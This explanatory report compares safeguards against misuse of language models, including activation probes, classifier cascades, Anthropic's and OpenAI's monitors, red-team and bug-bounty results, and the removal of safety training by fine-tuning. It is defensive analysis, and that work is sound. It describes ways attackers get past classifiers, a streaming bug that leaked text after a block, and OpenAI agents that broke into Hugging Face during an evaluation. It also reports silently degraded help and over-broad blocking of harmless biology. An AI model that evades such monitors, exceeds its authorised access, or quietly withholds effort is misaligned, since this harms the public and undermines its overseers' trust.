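There may be better ways to choose a partner than by its developer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected open-ended responses from 38 models and measured how much space a text-compression program could save by compressing two models' responses together. The program saves more when the responses share patterns. After correcting for the mix of characters in the responses, they compared this measure with the models' mistakes on ten other benchmarks. The least similar pairs still had some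 excess agreement on wrong answers, but about half as much as the most similar pairs. Nobody has shown that the measure predicts which jailbreaks two models will both miss.

A second check's accuracy on its own can mislead the operator adding it. Yang added rules about cloud computing to the original set, which lowered its miss rate by 20% under the stricter scoring. But when combined with any three of the four judges, the larger set caught no more harmful actions than the original set, because the judges had already caught the additional ones.

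## What do probes inside the generating model add, and what does each arrangement cost?

A second check is most useful if it adds little computation and misses different attacks from the first. A probe could meet both conditions, since it reuses activations the generating model has already computed and doesn't depend on another model's classification of the text. The probe that screens all traffic in Anthropic's 2026 system has the most published detail.

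### How the probe scores an exchange

At each token t, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations from all the generating model's layers at that token, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function converts z_t to a probability of harm. The activations depend on the prompt and the response so far, so the probe's score reflects both. In the team's tests, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and using fewer layers gave worse results.

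A single token can get a high score by chance, so during training the team averages z over the latest 16 tokens. The average then rises only when the probe's scores are consistently high. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. The running system replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score with the previous average, so the system stores one number instead of the last 16 scores.

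As with the response classifier, labelling whole exchanges pushes the score towards 0.5 throughout a harmless opening that sometimes leads to harm. A low score there does no damage, because the system can still stop the response when the harmful part begins. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each token's loss a weight that depends on the probe's own score:

weight_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), summed over all positions s

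loss = Σ weight_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), summed over all positions t

Here z̄_t is the averaged score, σ is the sigmoid function, and y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores, and the team set it to 1. Here is an example with four invented scores:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged score | −3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
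| Probability of harm | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Weight | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.948 |
| Cross-entropy if the exchange is harmful | 3.05 | 3.05 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy if the exchange is harmless | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.05 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's low score for the opening and high score for the ending are both correct. The weighted loss is 0.09, whereas a plain average of the four losses would be 1.71, nearly all of it from the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is 2.92, compared with a plain average of 0.96. The heavier penalty makes sense because a single false alarm ends a streamed response.

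Giving every token a low score doesn't avoid the penalty, because the weights always add up to 1. If all four scores in a harmful exchange were −3, each position would have a weight of 0.25 and the loss would be 3.05.

Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. The combination also beat the running-maximum losses that Sharma and colleagues developed for their response classifier.

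### Finding a short request in a very long prompt

The simplest way to score a whole prompt is to average the scores of all its tokens. This works badly for long prompts. If someone inserts a 200-token request into 900,000 tokens of code, the request makes up only about 0.02% of the tokens being averaged.

In an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to fix this by computing a moving average along the prompt and taking its highest value. This worked much better than averaging over the whole prompt, but a longer prompt gives the moving average more chances to reach a high value by accident.

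*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious both problems can be. The team at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the prompt, and the team compared them with Flash itself, instructed to classify the same prompts. The table shows each method's false alarms on long prompts of ordinary code and the share of attacks it missed, for several kinds of attack.

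| Method | False alarms, long ordinary code | Missed, long prompts | Missed, attacks over several turns | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepMind's selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

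The moving-average probe missed the fewest attacks overall, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe DeepMind selected flagged 11% of them. DeepMind's probe computes a weighted average over each ten-token window, using learned weights, and takes the highest result. Like Anthropic's 16-token average, this favours evidence that lasts for several tokens.

Another solution is to train the probe on long prompts. This probe missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations for long prompts don't fit in the processors' fast memory.

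Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates into one score that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. On this score, the selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for prompted Flash. They write in one place that another of their probes outperformed all the language models, but in their results table that probe's error is 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

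The selected probe's main weakness was attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. It missed twice as many of these as Flash did. Google has deployed probes based on this research in Gemini, but the paper says its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Computation per token

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation a probe needs using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They assume the 27-billion-parameter version has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, which comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter version would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

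The assumed dimensions seem to be wrong. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog, shows that the 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers with 5,376 activations each. The probe would therefore need about 667,000 operations per token. The estimate for the separate classifier is more accurate. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists about 3.9 billion parameters for the smaller model's text-processing part, which gives 7.8 billion operations per token at two per parameter. The classifier then needs about 12,000 times as much computation as the probe, instead of 21,000 times, and the probe's share is still negligible.

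In the earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several ways of reusing the generating model's computation. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons, and compared these classifiers with dedicated ones of different sizes. The figures below give each classifier's computation as a percentage of the generating model's. The figures for classifiers that reuse computation are partly illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential.

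| Method | Extra computation | Performance compared with dedicated classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than one costing 0.6% |
| Probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Last layer retrained to classify | 4.25% | Similar to one costing 25% |

The moving-average probe and the retrained layer seem effective for the compute they use. Adding a question about harm can help the model gather the relevant evidence in one place, but processing the question uses most of the compute that would otherwise be saved. Retraining more layers did not clearly improve the results.

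The study measured performance at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Even the lowest rate is twice the flag rate of Anthropic's current system, although the rates would be lower on ordinary traffic because many of the test's harmless prompts looked suspicious. The small dedicated classifiers could also have done better with more training, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this might make these classifiers the better choice.

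### Do probes and separate classifiers miss different attacks?

For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate pair classifiers, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third of its size. They used about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not in the training data, and set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

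The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and nearly matched Haiku. Averaging the probe's and Haiku's scores worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining Haiku with the smaller classifier, even though the smaller classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe.

The likely reason is that the probe and Haiku made more independent errors. Their scores ranked the attacks less similarly than the scores of the two separate classifiers did. This measure covers all the scores, not just the misses, so it can't be used in the formula for joint miss rates. Some of the independence could also come from the choice of model rather than from reading activations, because the probe used Sonnet 4 while the separate classifiers came from smaller models.

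The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it, which usually makes results look too good. That probably had little effect here, because there was only one number to choose and equal weights worked almost as well.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. WildChat probably contains little advanced chemistry, so a probe can flag the same share of WildChat conversations as another classifier and still flag more of chemists' harmless requests.

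Anthropic also says probes are harder to fool, because manipulating Claude's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its output. This is plausible for disguised answers, and probes did well on the ciphers discussed earlier. But the exchanges in this test came from attacks on other defences. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned in 2025 that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

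Probes may also be less accurate on unfamiliar attacks. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes on five open models to predict from the prompt whether a jailbreak would succeed. For attack types included in their training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and over 80% for three of the models. When the researchers left an attack type out of training, average accuracy on it was typically below 70%, and some probes did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

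These results are a reason for caution about Anthropic's design, but they don't test it directly. Predicting whether a particular model will comply with a jailbreak is a different task from recognising a harmful exchange, and these probes were not given responses. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Still, the results suggest that different jailbreaks affect a model's activations differently, so a probe needs varied training data just as a text classifier does.

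### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

In a cascade, the average cost per exchange is:

cost = c₁ + f · c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the compute used by the first and second classifiers, and f is the share of exchanges that the first passes on. Anthropic's first cascade used the two separate classifiers from the previous test. If running Haiku takes 1 unit of compute, the smaller classifier, which ran first, takes about 0.33. It passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the first classifier used more than three-quarters of that.

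Replacing the first classifier with a probe removes almost all of that cost. The final system passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so it costs about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much as the first cascade. When the probe passes on an exchange, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

The operator can set a low threshold for the probe because exchanges that cross it only go to a second classifier. Without that classifier, the system would refuse one exchange in 18 at the same threshold.

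However, a cascade misses any attack that the first classifier doesn't pass on. If the first passes on 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. An attacker could also focus on fooling the weaker first classifier, since an exchange that it scores low never reaches the second.

On a fixed set of attacks, though, a cascade can do slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw this in 2025 and suggest that the first classifier screened out more of the second's false alarms than of its correct detections. They caution that the advantage may disappear if attackers find prompts that reliably get past the first classifier.

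DeepMind's cascade lets the probe make more of the decisions. It accepts prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the ones in between to a language model. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of their probe and Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap for most of the settings they tried, so the saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy. A probe that can flag prompts by itself also needs to be more reliable than one that only passes them on, because nothing corrects its mistakes on prompts with low or high scores.

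### Four generations of Anthropic's classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, the first two of which are the separate classifiers and the single pair classifier discussed earlier. Compute is given relative to the first system, and a high-risk vulnerability again means success on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Guarded model | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in production traffic |
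|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One pair classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two pair classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a pair classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

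Cascades account for only part of the reduction in compute. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third systems, and the updated Haiku classifier alone accounts for a factor of three. Most of the further reduction in the fourth system comes from the probe.

The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break is much weaker. With only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the rates of all three earlier systems. If the final system were as easy to break as the previous cascade, a result at least this good would occur about half the time. Replacing the first classifier with a probe saved a great deal of computation without any visible loss of robustness.

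Participants in the final system's red-teaming programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight questions. Participants found no such attack on the earlier two-stage cascade either, but experts working outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bug bounty therefore shows only what its participants can achieve, and a more determined attacker may do better.

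The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. The probe's higher flag rate on harmless science might be one reason, but the systems guarded different models at different times. The final system's refusal rate comes from a month-long trial that recorded what the classifier would have refused, while the other rates come from the first week of normal use.

### Why the older figures aren't directly comparable

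The final system's 0.05% refusal rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% Anthropic measured for its more recent version of separate classifiers. Anthropic also describes it as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but that figure was the *increase* in refusals, about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all traffic that was flagged. The classifiers also followed different rules, since the original ones covered only chemical weapons.

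The compute figures are also easy to confuse because they have different baselines. The 23.7% overhead that Sharma and colleagues reported is a percentage of the generating model's computation, while the 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the computation an earlier classifier system used. If that earlier system also added about 23.7%, the final one would add 0.035 × 23.7%, or about 0.8%, which is close to the 1% that Anthropic gives.

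The 1% overhead is for classifiers guarding Claude Opus 4. The same system would add a larger percentage to a smaller model, because the smaller model uses less compute to begin with. A company with a small chatbot could find a Haiku-sized classifier expensive even if it read only 5.5% of exchanges.

### How many flags are correct?

A flag rate of 0.05% sounds very accurate, but most of the flags can still be wrong. Suppose that 10 of every million exchanges are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of them:

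| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 491 | 999,499 | 999,990 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 500 flags, 9 (1.8%) are correct. The classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in 2,000 harmless exchanges, but there are 100,000 times as many harmless exchanges as harmful ones. If 100 exchanges per million were harmful instead of 10, and the flag rate stayed the same, 90 of the 500 flags would be correct.

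These figures are only illustrations, because the true share of harmful exchanges is unknown. Still, they show why a flag should have mild consequences. Stopping only the flagged response would inconvenience 491 honest users per million exchanges, which may be acceptable in order to block nine sets of weapons instructions. Closing an account after one flag would be much harder to justify.

By the same arithmetic, the probe needs a second classifier behind it. If the probe forwards 5.5% of a million exchanges, the second classifier receives 55,000, of which at most ten are harmful. It must clear about 54,500 of the 55,000 to bring the flag rate down to 0.05%.

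### Delay and streaming

Users notice the wait before the first word and any pauses while the response appears. A prompt classifier doesn't have to lengthen the first wait. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a small one can run at the same time as the generating model and finish reading the prompt first. Adding a question about harm for the generating model to process does cause a delay, another disadvantage of that method.

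A probe can produce its score at the same time as the model produces the next token. A separate classifier can process a token only after the model has produced it, so it is always at least one step behind. If it checks tokens in batches, the system must either hold back each batch until the check is finished or risk showing text to the user before the classifier flags it. A cascade limits this delay to the small share of exchanges that the first classifier passes on to the next stage.

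The system also has to act on the verdict promptly. The 2025 fault that released up to 128 tokens after a flag gave red teamers roughly 100 more words of each response, enough for a step or two of instructions. The classifier had worked correctly, so a test that recorded only its scores would have counted these attacks as blocked. Cunningham and colleagues report that similar bugs also created effective jailbreaks during their development. They recommend testing the complete system, which means checking what text reaches the user.

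## How do developers divide the work between the model and separate classifiers?

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate classifiers on live traffic, and review accounts for misuse afterwards. Anthropic describes its classifiers as one part of a broader set of safeguards.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and was at first available only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train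 a competing model. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5's classifiers blocked most requests related to biology or chemistry.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a classifier fires, the system sends the request to a less capable model and tells the user. Requests about biology and chemistry currently go to Claude Opus 5, and requests for offensive hacking techniques go to Claude Opus 4.8. The conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, which may trigger the classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation. Companies that use the model through Anthropic's API get no substitute answer unless they set up this fallback themselves.

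The classifiers read everything the model reads, including search results, files and saved memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. She et al. found that even harmless retrieved passages can change a guard model's verdict, so such material may cause some of Fable 5's false alarms.

The fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, which lets Anthropic make its classifiers much stricter. At launch they fired in just under 5% of sessions. That isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, because one session can contain many exchanges and the newer classifiers cover far more subjects. A chatbot that refused outright in one session out of 20 would be hard to sell, but with the fallback, most of those users still get an answer from a capable model.

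The protection gained by sending a request to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 depends on how much less Opus 4.8 could help an attacker. The Opus models also have their own safeguards, and users of both Opus 5 and Fable 5 can choose what happens when a classifier fires.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts has to pay for each one. Anthropic charges for blocked requests about biology and distillation, and for some about developing advanced language models, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at this stage, presumably because more of those blocks are mistakes.

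### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

OpenAI built a cascade for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 system that browses the web and uses other tools. It treated the agent as having "High" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. OpenAI first trained the agent to refuse all help with biological weapons and never to give detailed, usable help on dual-use biology, which could serve medicine or weapons.

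A fast topic classifier then decides whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides which category, if any, of a biological threat taxonomy the response belongs to, and whether the user may see it. The two tiers check user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers across all of the agent's traffic.

| Safeguard | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model training alone | Hard prompts from red teamers with biosafety-related PhDs | 87.9% of responses not unsafe |
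| Model training alone | Filtered prompts resembling risky real traffic | 96.9% of responses not unsafe |
| Topic classifier | Prompts and responses resembling ordinary traffic | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Past misses and borderline cases | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% |

If both recall figures applied to the same harmful exchanges and the two tiers failed independently, the cascade would catch about 80% of them (0.960 × 0.838). Training let through 12.1% of the red teamers' prompts, so adding the cascade would reduce that to about 2.4%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI measured how well the topic classifier recognised biology, and most weapons questions are probably easier to recognise as biology than borderline material is. The reasoning monitor's test also deliberately included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so its recall on ordinary harmful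 requests could be higher. But a prompt that disguises its subject might get past the model's training and both tiers.

The monitor also has a timing problem. OpenAI acknowledges that forbidden information could briefly appear in a summary of the agent's reasoning before the system blocks the final answer. It considers the risk limited because the summaries are unlikely to contain enough detail.

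OpenAI has since extended its safeguards to hacking. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes its first general-purpose model with protections for "High" cybersecurity capability. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reached the next and highest level, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with suitable tools Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. It also strengthened the checks outside the model, adding further protections against misuse as well as monitoring that can stop activity the user may not have authorised.

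### A self-check that reports but doesn't block

Since June 2026 Anthropic has also asked Claude to judge its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a compact assessment stating whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little compute because the system has already processed the conversation.

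On Fable 5, the self-check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another language model, so they can't reveal harmful conversations that both missed.

A 1% false-positive rate is much too high for blocking, since it is 20 times the flag rate of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, so Anthropic uses the self-check only to find conversations for later review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the company still relies on its real-time safeguards to block harmful requests.

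The instruction comes at the end of the existing conversation, which still contains the attacker's prompt. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own work more leniently in an existing conversation than in a new context. Anthropic accepts that the self-check can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get around it. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified, and that it helped improve the other classifiers. This is good evidence that a self-check can usefully supplement separate classifiers, but it doesn't show how well a self-check would perform alone.

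Reviewing conversations afterwards also helps detect harm that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 be retained for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Many business customers had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposed storing the data in cloud systems that the customer controls. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that this approach had entered public testing.

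OpenAI expects someone building a biological weapon to need its model for weeks or months, which gives the company time to find and ban the account. It considers the risk from combining harmless answers across sessions low, based on a test in which people without biology training answered questions about creating two biological agents. Access to ChatGPT agent had no large effect on their scores. But each quiz lasted only an hour, and the study was designed to detect only a large effect, so it provides little evidence about a user who collects harmless answers over several months.

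### Repairing a classifier without retraining the model

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that a developer can fix a classifier quickly. The researchers took a few examples of a new jailbreak, had a language model write many variations, and used these to fine-tune a prompt classifier. With just one example of each jailbreaking strategy, this method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on similar attacks and more than 15 on less similar variants.

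The larger figure shows how well the repair handles the attack that led to it. The smaller figure is more relevant when an attacker notices the repair and changes the prompt. Someone has to notice the jailbreak before it can be repaired.

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it couldn't check their nationality in real time. To fix the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them.

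The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure is for the technique in the report, so it corresponds to the easier of the two tests in *Rapid Response*.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Fable 5's classifiers have a deliberate "safety margin" and block many requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. An attacker can therefore get past the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. To distinguish such cases from serious ones, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would take,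 and how easily others could find the technique.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the constitution for its biology classifier to include more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, then retrained the classifier on new data. Fallbacks related to biology fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't report how many additional dangerous requests get through. Part of the reduction comes from allowing content that the old rules blocked on purpose, so not all of it reflects better accuracy.

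These cases are strong evidence that separate classifiers are practical to update. Within two months of launch, Anthropic made one classifier stricter and another more permissive, and its descriptions of these changes don't mention retraining Fable 5. OpenAI's procedure for newly discovered jailbreaks includes patching the automated systems and deciding whether the model needs retraining.

### Different rules for vetted users

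If a separate classifier does the blocking, a developer can turn it off for one account, as with Mythos 5. A virologist can then get an answer to a question that stays blocked for an anonymous user. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. The later Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards instead of removing them.

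Trained refusal makes it harder to vary restrictions by customer. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed help on dual-use biology, but it also planned a "less restricted version" that would give vetted customers that help while still blocking weapons requests. Turning off the monitor wouldn't be enough if the model still refused, so OpenAI would presumably need different weights or a way for the model to recognise trusted customers. If the model relied on text to identify them, an attacker could falsely claim to be trusted. A setting outside the conversation would avoid that weakness.

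So the argument from tiered access works only if the developer does not make the model refuse tasks that vetted users may need help with. The classifiers are then the general public's main protection from the model's ability to do those tasks, so a classifier failure matters more.

Giving vetted users access also makes their accounts more valuable to steal. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. OpenAI is releasing Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue, a programme meant to expand defensive use.

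### What outside testers found

When safeguards are separate from the model, testers can measure each independently. Anthropic ran cybersecurity evaluations on Fable 5 with its classifiers set to block, and the model made no progress on the tasks. Mythos 5 is the same model with those safeguards lifted, so comparing the two shows what the classifiers prevent. The result shows that the classifiers cover the right subjects, but the evaluations did not test whether they resist jailbreaks, because nobody was trying to evade them.

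Testing a model without its trained refusals takes more work, because developers can't just switch them off. OpenAI had biology experts use a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent to find out what it could do. That version was trained differently, so its abilities may not exactly match those of the released model.

Attempts to break the complete systems are more informative. The testers included two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the research organisation FAR.AI.

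| Tester | System | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 red teamers with biosafety-related PhDs | ChatGPT agent before release | 179 submissions | 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI | Early versions of ChatGPT agent's safeguards | Four rounds, with non-public information | Seven universal attacks |
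| Bug bounty participants | Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | Brief initial test | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |

OpenAI says it patched all seven of AISI's attacks, and that it either fixed each of the 16 serious submissions or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text. It also began on an older model with earlier safeguards. The seven attacks therefore show that expert testers can find serious weaknesses a developer has missed, but not how hard the released system was to break.

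Bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in a short test. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for the model. It says that preventing them completely is probably impossible, and it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

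CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment is weaker evidence than the figures in the table because it includes no success rate or measure of effort. Those figures also come from the developers' own reports, and the developers chose what to include.

FAR.AI found ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. This risk is a reason to keep some safety training in the model even when the monitor performs well.

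OpenAI also tested its account enforcement by running two days of red-team traffic through the usual process. The process flagged every active red teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. Red teamers send many suspicious requests in a short time, though, so someone who asked one careful question a week would be harder to find.

### When users have the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't make anyone run a classifier alongside it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and similar open classifiers help operators who want protection, but an attacker who downloads the generating model can run it without them. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so it still applies when someone runs the model on their own computer.

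A model's safety training is fairly easy to remove, however. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, though less severely. Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it without getting the examples past a provider's checks.

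OpenAI took this into account before releasing its open gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" capability level in both areas. OpenAI therefore based its case for release on the model's limited capabilities rather than on its refusals.

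Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data may be a more durable safeguard than teaching the model to withhold it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered dual-use biology text out of the pretraining data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering also rules out tiered access, because developers can't unlock knowledge for a vetted biologist if the model never learned it.

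A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still run the model without its external safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later said that its production safeguards at the time would probably have prevented this, which implies that at least some of them were missing. Refusal trained into the model would have remained unless OpenAI had removed it, but it would have made the model's full abilities harder to measure.

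### Partial answers and the cost to ability

A classifier that can only allow or block an answer is badly suited to a question that deserves a general explanation without the dangerous details. The generating model can write that explanation. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to do this for dual-use biology and trained all its GPT-5 models with "safe-completions". This method rewards the most helpful answer the safety policy allows, instead of making the model choose between full help and refusal.

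Anthropic's fallback gives a separate classifier some of the flexibility of safe completions, since the user still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. That model lacks some of Fable 5's abilities, whereas a model giving a safe completion has the knowledge it withholds, and a jailbreak might get it to reveal more. The fallback is cruder for honest users because even the harmless parts of the answer come from the weaker model.

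Partial answers can also mislead people if the developer doesn't disclose them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a restriction that made its help less effective on requests about developing advanced language models, and users weren't notified when this happened. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and critics' objection that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them that it won't. Anthropic soon apologised. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quoted its announcement that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic revised the model's system card to reflect the change.

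*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of safety training on models that had already learned to reason through problems step by step. The models became safer but less accurate on reasoning tests. Training on short, direct refusals improved safety more than training on examples with written reasoning, but it also reduced accuracy more. These were open models with safety training added at the end, so a developer that mixes safety examples into the rest of its training might lose less accuracy.

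Separate classifiers avoid this drawback for most users. Anthropic says that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. Both models had the same safety training, so the comparison can't show whether that training lowered their performance. The classifiers' drawbacks fall almost entirely on people who work in the blocked subjects, and Anthropic still advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.
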